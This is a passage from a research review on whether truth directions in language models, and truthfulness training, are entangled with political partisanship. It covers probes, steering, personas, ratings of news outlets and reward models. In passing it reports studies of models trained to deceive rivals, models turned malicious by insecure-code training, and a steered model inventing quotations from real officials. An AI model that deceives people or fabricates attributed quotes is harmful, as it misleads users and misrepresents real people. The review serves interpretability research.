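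Another experiment tested how models extend an agent's record to a new subject. Four new agents appeared in training with three operators but never with a fourth. When the data had a truthful cluster, the model predicted that the most reliable new agent would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and the least reliable one would use the false meaning. Without the cluster, it predicted the false meaning even for the most reliable new agent, whose closest match among the other agents in training had been wrong about that operator.

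This result bears most directly on politics. The model predicted how accurate a speaker would be on one subject from the record of speakers who resembled that speaker on other subjects. If accuracy correlates with party on some subjects, a model could extend that correlation to subjects where it does not hold.

Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent the equation belonged to. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker. If large models do the same, truthfulness training may mostly change which speaker's answer the model outputs. But the artificial world was much simpler than the internet. Every line named the agent, whereas a real model must infer the source from the text. The truthful agents in the artificial world also agreed about nearly everything.

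### Later work on personas

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) places the persona hypothesis in a line of work on how language models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's author. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea from truthfulness to the whole character of an AI assistant. They argue that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant.

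One way to predict what a training example will do is to ask what sort of character would give that response to that input. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. This explains some strange results. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for also began to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training did not have this effect when users explicitly asked for insecure code, since following a request is not a sign of malice.

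The same question applies to truthfulness training. People of any politics might correctly say that water boils at 100°C at sea level, so training on this example should not change a model's politics. Training on a correct answer written like a column in a partisan magazine might, because fewer kinds of character would write it that way. The persona selection model therefore predicts that the wording and setting of true examples matter as well as their truth.

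In the figures for Congress from Lasser and colleagues, an untrustworthy link was a strong sign of one party. A trustworthy link would reveal little, since about 51 percent of them would come from Democrats if each party shared the same number of links. If truth and party were related in the same way in a model's training examples, imitating the true examples would reveal little about party, but contrasting them with the false examples would reveal much more.

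Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and their evidence comes mainly from experiments on other traits. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that how widely a learned behaviour spreads may depend on how the persona evoked in training relates to the model's default persona. A political effect could then depend on whether the training examples look like ordinary assistant answers or like the work of a particular author.

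If a model represented truth only as "what this speaker believes", changing the speaker should change which claims the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims that the character would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light.

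The model played the characters convincingly, but its truth readings barely changed. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the readings for these outdated beliefs by only 0.05, and a deeper form of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that made a model broadly malicious raised the readings for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28.

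So the truth direction only partly follows the speaker, at least for settled scientific facts. Role-play consistently lowered the readings less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics. Contested political claims may behave differently, since Kozlowski and colleagues report that instructing a model to answer as a liberal or a conservative shifts its truth readings on such claims.

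### Tracking content instead of speakers

A model might also separate true from false by content alone. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the training text consists of pairs of statements that are either both true or both random, with no authors or differences in style. The model first memorises the facts and only much later forms a truth direction. By then, it can compare the first statement with the facts it has memorised and adjust its confidence in predicting the second accordingly.

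Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on real text, shows a similar sensitivity. Ravfogel and colleagues put two sentences before a factual statement and measured the probability the model gave to the correct last word. That probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. All the sentences were simple factual assertions of the same kind, so style cannot easily explain the difference.

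It is less clear that true statements cluster together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label means the article presents the event as not having happened. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" would be labelled "certain-false" even if the sentence is true. The clustering may therefore reflect negation more than falsehood.

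*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models prefer correct content when nothing else distinguishes it from incorrect content. Each maths problem appeared twice in the training data, once solved correctly and once with an error, in the same format and with no author given. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent of the probability to the correct solution, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Smaller models showed no preference in the main experiment.

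When the errors followed a single consistent false rule, the preference for correct answers generally disappeared in models of every size. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour truth because true statements are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not. Models do slightly prefer scattered true answers to scattered errors, but the cause is unknown.

Political falsehoods are often consistent. A conspiracy theory, on either side of politics, gives the same explanation for many events, and its supporters repeat it in similar words. If Krestnikov's result extends to such material, a model could not identify these falsehoods by inconsistency alone. Clues about the source would then be more useful, and those clues could include the source's political identity.

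Models can learn to use such clues even when the clues themselves are meaningless. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and gave a model definitions of them. Each definition began with one of two random strings. One string marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and the other marked definitions that did not.

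The researchers then trained the model on new, correct definitions and asked it about the people. It answered better when the definition began with the string that had been reliable before. The effect was small, but it grew with model size and with the strength of the link between string and reliability. But in one test, the model did even better on definitions with a completely new string, which the researchers could not explain.

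A party label, a slogan or a newspaper's name could work like one of these strings. A model that learned to associate it with accuracy would then absorb more from later text that contained it, so an early association between group and accuracy would grow during training. But this experiment used no political labels, and real text rarely marks its source so clearly.

The two accounts are compatible. A model can judge a sentence about Paris by checking it against stored facts, and still judge a disputed claim about election fraud by who is likely to have said it. If so, truth and group identity would be most entangled on topics where the model has the fewest stored facts.

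### The politics of the training text

Researchers know more about the politics of training data than about its accuracy.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six English-language datasets used to train three families of open models. They excluded code and mathematics subsets and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Pre-training uses most of the text, while later stages teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

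| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 instruction data | Fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

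The great majority of documents are neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance is largest in the data used for later training. It may be larger than measured, because the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones when Ceron and colleagues checked it against human labels.

They also counted documents from well-known news outlets, but this count is only weak evidence of the imbalance. In the three datasets that record web addresses, between 80 and 86 percent of the documents matched to an outlet came from a left-leaning one. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79 percent, were left-leaning to begin with. The evidence is especially weak for Dolmino 3, where the share was 80 percent.

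The models' positions also resemble those in their training data. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare, the correlation between the positions in a dataset and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and for Pythia, the model trained on The Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation does not show that the data caused the models' positions.

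A dataset can also lean left without linking truth to the left. If 80 percent of its political documents leaned left but documents on both sides were equally accurate, a true statement would have an 80 percent chance of coming from the left, the same as any other statement. The right-leaning documents could even be the more accurate ones. Ceron and colleagues did not rate accuracy, and they leave the relation between political positions and factuality for future work. The sharing studies do cover accuracy, but only on social media.

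A model could still link the majority's opinions with truth because they appear more often in training. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often. If real models also treat frequency as a sign of truth, a more common opinion could end up closer to the true side, even if its supporters are no more accurate than anyone else. The effect would favor whichever group's opinions were more common in the data.

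### How a truth direction can tilt

Even if a model keeps truth and politics completely separate, a researcher can mix them by choosing the wrong examples. A small calculation shows how. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let g be +1 for text from one political group and −1 for text from the other. Suppose that the activation is

h = t·u + g·v + noise

where u is the model's own direction for truth and v is the partisan direction. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Either party can be the group with g = +1.

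Let ρ be the correlation between t and g in the examples. With equal numbers of true and false statements and of texts from each group, ρ = 0.4 means that one group supplies 70 percent of the true statements and 30 percent of the false ones. The average of g is then 0.4 among true statements and −0.4 among false ones, so

μ_true = u + ρv and μ_false = −u − ρv

The usual recipe for a truth direction subtracts one mean from the other:

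d = μ_true − μ_false = 2(u + ρv)

The result is no longer u. Its cosine with the partisan direction, which would be 0 if they were at right angles and 1 if they were the same, is

cos(d, v) = ρ / √(1 + ρ²) = 0.4 / √1.16 ≈ 0.37

Steering along d therefore moves the activation 0.4 units toward one group for every unit it moves toward truth. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with this kind of difference of means. Their examples were about languages people speak, so they had little reason to expect a political tilt.

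A value of 0.4 is plausible for political text. In the earlier figures for Congress, with g = +1 for Democrats and equal numbers of links from each party, the average of g is about 0.02 among trustworthy links and −0.80 among untrustworthy ones. Half the difference is 0.41, so the truth direction would be proportional to u + 0.41v. Nearly all of this tilt comes from the false examples. The calculation uses site reliability as a proxy for truth. A dataset in which most falsehoods came from Democrats would produce a tilt in the opposite direction.

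A probe that takes account of how activations vary does somewhat better. One standard method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the weights

θ ∝ Σ⁻¹(u + ρv), with Σ = σ²I + (1 − ρ²)vvᵀ

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same truth value. They vary more along v than in other directions, because both groups write some true statements and some false ones. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation, which leaves

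θ ∝ u + [ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²)]v

With ρ = 0.4 and σ² = 1, the number in brackets is 0.4 / 1.84 ≈ 0.22, and the cosine with v falls from 0.37 to about 0.21.

The probe keeps part of v because knowing the group helps to predict truth in these examples. It helps more when the noise is larger. The cosine rises from about 0.04 at σ² = 0.1 to about 0.31 at σ² = 4. A probe should therefore rely on group identity most for statements whose truth the model represents weakly, which may well include disputed political claims.

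Balancing the examples removes this problem. If each group supplies half of the true statements and half of the false ones, ρ is zero and both methods recover u. Negation can also distort a truth direction, so the truth probe in *Social Priors* (2026) uses statements together with their negations to separate a general truth direction from one that depends on whether a statement contains "not". A researcher could use the same design with political group in place of negation.

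Balancing the examples doesn't remove an overlap between u and v. Suppose their cosine is 0.2. With perfectly balanced examples, the difference of means is proportional to u, so its cosine with the partisan direction v is still 0.2. The discriminant probe lowers this to about 0.1 when σ² = 1. If truth and group also have a correlation of 0.4 in the examples, the cosine for the difference of means rises to about 0.52. An overlap might arise if truth and group were correlated in the original training text, but it could have other causes.

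Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that a model has several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, and that a probe can pick up a mixture of them. The angle between two probes explained only 56 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another. Giving more weight to directions in which the test data varied a lot raised this to 98 percent.

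The direction that is best for detecting truth may also not be the one that changes answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. A cosine of 0.37 would therefore justify testing a model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show how far steering would shift the model's politics.

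### Four routes from truth to politics

The calculation separates the effect of unbalanced examples from that of overlapping representations, which a simple correlation would confuse. Style could also link truth with group identity. Suppose that true examples are more formal than false ones, and that formality has its own direction at right angles to the party direction v. The truth direction will then include some formality but have no overlap with v. Steering along it makes the model write more formally. If later layers treat formal writing as a sign of a particular political group, steering will also change the model's politics, despite the lack of overlap between the truth direction and v.

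Finally, the shift may come from the facts, when a test contains more false claims from one side than from the other.

| Route | What causes the shift | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced examples | One group supplies more of the true examples, or more of the false ones | The shift disappears when each group supplies half of both |
| Overlapping representations | The model's own directions for truth and party overlap | The shift remains after balancing both group and style, and extends to value statements |
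| Shared style | True examples and one group's writing have similar wording or tone | The shift follows the style when someone rewrites the same claim in another group's style |
| False political claims | The test contains more false claims that favour one side | The shift appears only on checkable claims, and reverses when the false claims favour the other side |

Balancing by party may leave style unbalanced, for instance if one party's true statements come from official reports and the other's from tweets. The shift would then remain after balancing and look like an overlap inside the model. Researchers would need to match style within each group to distinguish an effect of style from such an overlap.

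Rewriting a statement in a new style can change what it claims. "The tax cut raised the deficit" and "The tax giveaway blew a hole in the budget" differ in tone, but the second also criticises the policy. If a model scores the second version lower, the criticism may be the reason. Testing neutral facts in partisan styles, such as a correct boiling point written like a campaign speech, would avoid this problem, but such sentences are probably rare in the model's training data, which could also affect its scores.

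Value statements often also contain a forecast, as the clean energy item in the matched pairs does. A good test of overlap therefore needs statements that have political associations but make no claim about how the world works, such as "Loyalty matters more than fairness".

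## What do measurements inside models show about truth and partisanship?

The most direct test of entanglement would be to steer a model along a truth direction and then measure its political lean. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have mostly changed a model's politics instead, then checked its truth readings or the accuracy of what it writes.

### Truth readings under political personas

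For their truth probes, Kozlowski and colleagues built a set of 9,192 uncontroversial statements and kept 1,840 of them for testing. Each true statement has a false twin that differs by only a few words. In one pair, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in the true version and a romantic comedy in the false one. They trained the probes only on statements from this set and gave the model, Llama 3.1 8B, no instructions about whom to imitate.

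The team then froze the probes and applied them to 360 contested claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and Covid-19. The claims came in opposing pairs, one meant for liberals to endorse and the other for conservatives to endorse. The model processed each claim with no instructions, and again with a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican.

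On ordinary facts, the three kinds of probe were 94 to 99 percent accurate with no instructions. Neither persona changed this much, except that one kind of probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona.

The personas made a large difference to how the probes rated contested claims. With no instructions, a standard linear probe gave the liberal claims a median 86 percent probability of being true, which rose to 98 percent under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median for these claims fell well below 50 percent for all three kinds of probe. The conservative claims scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but the probes still rated many of them untrue. This matches the model's answers. For example, it rarely denied climate change, even when told to respond as a conservative.

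Since the probe's readings for liberal and conservative claims moved in opposite directions, the persona must change how the model represents the content of each claim. If it only added a fixed vector p to every activation at the probe's layer, the readings for all claims would shift by the same amount, θ · p.

Kozlowski and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the model's representations of 9,493 common words. With no instructions, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" barely correlated with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, this relationship reversed and was about as strong.

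The personas' associations also resemble those of real partisans. The team trained older, simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, using about 69 million tokens per side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models correlated with the differences between the two personas at an average of 0.64 across eight language models. A persona therefore seems to carry a group's associations, including ones unrelated to facts.

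The team repeated the probe tests on all of those eight models, which came from four families and ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Only one statistically significant difference went in the unexpected direction, for the conservative claims in the smallest model.

### What the persona results leave open

The 86 percent figure doesn't establish whether the model's truth direction leans left by default, because the contested claims differ in truth as well as in politics. A good truth probe should give false claims, such as the voter fraud claim, a low score. The study did not independently establish which of the 360 claims are true, so the figure fits both an accurate probe and a politically tilted one. The political labels are also uncertain, because they come from another language model's predictions of what each side would endorse, not from surveys.

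The same study includes a test on moral questions, where errors of fact matter less. The team trained separate probes on actions that are uncontroversially right or wrong, then applied them to 300 contested actions on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For the conservative actions, the three probes' median probability that an action was acceptable ranged from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one. Personas can clearly shift probe readings on values as well as facts. However, these probes were trained on morality, so the result does not show that a truth direction extends to values.

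The experiment's biggest limitation for the question of spillover is that it sets a model's politics and measures truth, rather than the reverse. An instruction to respond as a conservative Republican names the political identity, and it is a much stronger claim about how the model works to say that steering toward truth would evoke an identity nobody mentioned.

The steering experiments come closer to testing this. The team steered the model along each of 33 axes of meaning while it rated words on the other 32, which gave 1,056 ordered pairs. The alignment of two axes correlated with the spillover between them at 0.59 under the liberal persona and 0.74 under the conservative one. Squaring these figures suggests that alignment accounts for about 35 and 55 percent of the variation in spillover. Using the opposite persona's alignments lowered the correlations to 0.44 and 0.57.

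The angle between a truth direction and a partisan direction may also change with the persona. When two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one axis also tended to affect the other more under the liberal persona (the two differences had a correlation of 0.69). If truth and party behave like these axes, the same push toward truth could have different political effects depending on the model's instructions.

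### A partisan direction and invented quotations

Measuring that angle requires a partisan direction, such as the one Tam derived from congressional tweets. Tam used Llama 3.1 8B, as Kozlowski and colleagues did in their main tests. When asked directly, the model named the correct party for 64.4 percent of the tweets, but its activations contained much more information about party than its answers did.

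Tam used AUC to measure how well directions in the model's activations separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes on the first few layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and by layer 14 AUC had passed 0.92. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, the probe's direction scored 0.945, while the difference between the two parties' mean activations scored only 0.715.

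Tam takes the gap between 0.945 and 0.715 as a sign that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. That may be true, but the gap alone is weak evidence for it, because the probe's score also comes from a single direction. Discounting directions in which all tweets vary a lot, as discriminant analysis does, could produce such a gap. Two reasonable methods thus produce quite different partisan directions from the same tweets, so the angle between the partisan and truth directions would depend on which method a researcher chose.

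The direction also mixes party with subject matter. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One of the strongest Democratic features responded to talk of voting rights, and one of the strongest Republican features responded to attacks on the administration over tax enforcement, immigration and energy. All 30 of each feature's top tweets were by members of the matching party. Attacking the administration partly reflects being out of power, so a direction fitted to tweets from other years might look different.

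"Left" and "right" also cover several kinds of disagreement. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In one of the models, the activations for right-leaning statements about free markets partly overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberty. A truth direction could overlap with the economic direction but not the social one, or the reverse, and a single left–right axis would hide the difference.

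Tam then steered the model on 150 political prompts, with pushes of 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length. Some completions quoted real people, but Tam could not trace the quotations to them. When steered right on Medicare for All, the model quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30 percent. When steered left on expanding the Supreme Court, it quoted Barack Obama calling the idea a "grave threat" to democracy at an online fundraiser. The model also invented statements by the public health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky when pushed left, and by the physician Marc Siegel when pushed right.

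Tam changed the model's partisanship and its text became less accurate, whereas developers of truthfulness methods worry that steering toward truth will change partisanship. The simple formula for spillover is symmetrical, because d · p is the same whichever direction a researcher steers along, but the model's behaviour may not be. Political news is full of attributed quotations, so a push toward partisan text may lead the model to write in a form that calls for a quotation, which it then has to make up. There is no similar reason to expect that a push toward truth would make the model partisan.

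It is also unclear how much partisanship caused the model to invent sources. The study gives examples but does not report how often this happened, and it does not compare partisan steering with a random change of the same size to the model's activations. When Tam removed the partisan component instead of amplifying it, the model still produced a false byline, crediting a passage on the Supreme Court to the law professor Jonathan Turley. A small model may invent sources after any change to its activations, or even without one.

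In the Supreme Court example, the steered answers were also roughly the reverse of the parties' positions. The model argued against expanding the court when steered left. When steered right, it explained that Congress had changed the number of justices before and could lawfully do so again. The direction separates the parties' tweets very well, but steering along it does not reliably produce a party's policies.

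Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts with no explicit political content. When asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Steering barely changed its advice on cars or home energy.

### How stable is a truth direction?

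Comparing truth and party also requires a truth direction that stays the same across settings, but several studies suggest that it often changes.

How well a probe separates true sentences from false ones depends on which layer of the model it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, scoring the false ones above the true ones. This reversal disappeared only in the middle layers. Vicidomini found a similar reversal in a small model.

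The truth direction also depends on whether the prompt asks the model to judge a statement or only shows it one. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A researcher who compared a partisan direction with the truth directions found with and without the question could easily get two different angles.

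Probes trained on simple claims can also fail on harder ones. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored an AUC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the harder statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Many political claims are similarly hard. "Crime fell in most large cities last year" depends on dozens of separate facts, so a probe trained on statements about capitals may classify it poorly.

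Vicidomini's results support the same conclusion. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single truth axis reached an AUC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a full probe. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the axis fell to 0.638, while the full probe fell only to 0.841. A single axis cannot classify such varied material well, and contested political claims are at least as varied.

Truth readings also respond to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" and then read the truth of a conclusion such as "The children are wet". The premise changed the reading, as it should, but unrelated premises and even strings of random characters often did too. Moving the premise's representation along the truth direction also affected the reading of the conclusion,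 so the model seems to use this direction in its reasoning. A partisan article earlier in a conversation could shift the readings of later claims even if the truth and partisan directions were perpendicular.

### Truth readings that reverse

The largest changes appear over whole conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, and measured how well its activations separated right answers from wrong ones. Their score is

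margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the reading along the factuality direction, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. A negative margin means that wrong answers look more factual than right ones.

In one conversation, the model's lines described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared the model to be a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, while the margin for general science questions was roughly the same as before. Likewise, the model still answered 95 percent of the general questions correctly, but its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero.

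When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Explicitly fictional stories had much less effect, and the readings hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes come from the model's representations adapting to the role it is playing, rather than from a lasting change in what it knows.

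This closely resembles the result with political personas. In both studies, readings for ordinary facts held steady while readings for the topic at issue changed with the role. So testing a truth probe on ordinary facts gives little assurance that it works on contested ones.

A possible reason is that these probes never learned to separate truth from what the speaker would say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either, and more data from allies would not show which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

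With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so on those trials

AUC(required answer) = 1 − AUC(truth)

In a model trained to deceive rivals, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 as a detector of truth and 0.994 as a detector of the answer the model was required to give. A new probe trained on allies and rivals together recovered the true bit perfectly, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had erased or hidden the truth. The new probe had about twice as many examples, and the bit appeared in the prompt, so its success shows only that the information was still available.

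The argument applies almost unchanged to political personas. On uncontroversial facts, the truth, a liberal's answer and a conservative's answer are nearly always the same, so a probe trained on such facts could be detecting any of the three. On opposing political claims, the liberal's and conservative's answers differ, and a probe that had learned to detect what the current speaker would affirm would behave as the probes did in the persona study. The readings of the contested claims may therefore have changed only because the instructions changed what the model was going to say.

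The role-play experiment by Sturgeon, Africa and Black is some evidence against such a simple explanation. Truth readings barely changed during the role-play, so the probe was measuring more than the speaker's next answer, at least on settled science.

Training on examples where the truth and the speaker's answer differ should help, but it may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues tried a version of this by including examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers on purpose, so their factuality direction could not simply follow the expected answer. The readings still reversed in the later conversations.

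*Probing the Geometry of Truth (2025)* offers preliminary evidence that truth directions hold up across logical changes such as negation in stronger models but not in weaker ones. Nearly all the models in these studies are small, so current systems may be more consistent. But in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, truth readings reversed more in larger models than in smaller ones when the model's role changed, which can happen even if a model handles negation correctly.

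### How models rate news outlets

Models' ratings of news outlets also show how they connect truth with political groups, and these ratings can be compared with human ones. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models could rate most of the outlets on the list, though larger models declined more often than smaller ones because they lacked information.

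Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three 2024 models text from the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it considers unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it considers reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable.

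All three models called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable substantially more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones. They also tended to overrate sites in the centre and on the left. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 sites for each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard rating, so that the number of sites on each side could not affect the comparison. The models justified "unreliable" verdicts with terms such as "Trump", "Biden", "deep state" and "fake news", and often justified "reliable" ones with "local news".

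A model can produce this pattern by treating political lean as evidence about reliability. In an invented example, 80 percent of left-leaning sites and 30 percent of right-leaning sites are reliable, and reliable sites are twice as likely as unreliable ones to have a certain kind of homepage. Seeing that homepage raises the probability that a left-leaning site is reliable from 80 to 89 percent, and that a right-leaning site is reliable from 30 to 46 percent. A model that reasoned perfectly from these numbers would call the left-leaning site reliable and the right-leaning site unreliable, even if their homepages were the same. It would make fewer mistakes overall than one that ignored political lean, but its mistakes would fall mainly on reliable right-leaning sites and unreliable left-leaning ones.

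Other explanations are possible. NewsGuard's verdict depends on a cut-off score. If reliable right-leaning sites tend to score just above it, even an unbiased model would misjudge them more often. NewsGuard also considers things a homepage may not show, such as how a site handles corrections. The comparison assumes that NewsGuard's ratings are correct, so ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, like those in the studies of sharing on Twitter, would be a useful second standard.

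Models also respond strongly to an outlet's name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six non-political articles, changing only the masthead, and asked a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, whether the source was credible. Between "yes" and "no", the model gave "yes" a probability of 99.8 percent for the *New York Times*, 81 percent for the *Daily Mail* and 1 percent for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with so few outlets the uncertainty interval is very wide, from 0.26 to 1.

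An outlet's name is fair evidence of its credibility, but in a further test the model judged even an article full of warning signs favourably when it carried a trusted outlet's name. The name counted for about 1.8 times as much as the content. The most notable error favoured the right. The model rated the *Daily Mail* slightly above the left-leaning *Daily Mirror*, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mail* low and the *Mirror* higher. None of the four high-credibility outlets leans right, so the experiment cannot separate trust in good journalism from trust in centrist and left-leaning outlets.

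Preferences between outlets can also look like political bias. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust? (2026)* reports that models, especially large ones, strongly prefer some sources to others, and that accounting for this substantially changes conclusions about the models' politics. A model that chooses an article from a left-leaning newspaper may be responding to the newspaper's reputation rather than the article's position.

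### The missing experiment

Existing data probably contain the nearest thing to a direct test. The 33 axes of Kozlowski and colleagues include both true–false and liberal–conservative, so the 1,056 pairs must include steering along true–false while the model rates words on liberal–conservative. The paper reports only the overall pattern, not the result for that pair. Even that result would show only whether the model links a word such as "farm" more with liberals or conservatives, not what positions the model itself takes.

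A proper test could use existing methods. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered models along political directions and measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. The steering shifted the models' answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Their technique, steering with a difference of means, comes from earlier work on truthfulness. A researcher could repeat this procedure with a direction derived from true and false statements.

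The angle between the truth and partisan directions would take even less work to measure. Tam's partisan direction comes from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Kozlowski and colleagues read truth from layer 17 of the same model in their comparison across models. Someone would need to fit both directions at the same layer and compute their cosine. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. A cosine of 0.05 could therefore be clearly different from chance and still have almost no effect on behaviour. Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so chance overlaps would probably be larger than 0.016.

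Because truth directions are unstable, a researcher would have to repeat both tests at several layers, with and without a question before each statement, and at different points in a conversation. In some of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the same steering had opposite effects on the model's answers early and late in the conversation. Steering toward truth might therefore leave a model's politics unchanged in its first answer but shift them in its tenth.

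## Does training or instructing a model to be truthful change its politics?

Training has so far provided a more direct test than steering. Earlier studies had found that language models lean further left after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually aims to make a model helpful, harmless and truthful at once. Fulay and colleagues wanted to know which of these aims, if any, shifts a model's politics. To isolate truthfulness, they trained reward models only to prefer true text to false text, then checked how those models scored political statements.

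### Reward models trained on plain facts

The team used four datasets. TruthfulQA supplied common misconceptions, SciQ supplied science questions, and FEVER supplied claims about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia. For the fourth, the team had GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods, such as "orangutans are great apes" and "saturn is the fourth planet from the sun".

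A reward model learns from pairs, in this case one true text and one false one. Training usually tries to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r_true − r_false)

where r_true and r_false are the scores the model gives to the two texts. The loss falls as the true text's lead grows, whether the model is detecting truth or something that merely accompanies it.

The team started with three models from Pythia, a family of open models whose original training text is public. The three have 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained each model size on each of four datasets, and repeated each of these 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. It then had every trained model score TwinViews-13k, the team's collection of matched political pairs.

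In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. If each combination had an independent, even chance of leaning either way, 11 or more would lean left only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the combinations aren't independent, since every model started from the same kind of pre-training and scored the same political pairs, so this figure overstates the certainty of the result. Larger models usually leaned further left.

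Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and again the larger ones leaned further, although the models also differed in data and training methods.

### Checks for political content and style

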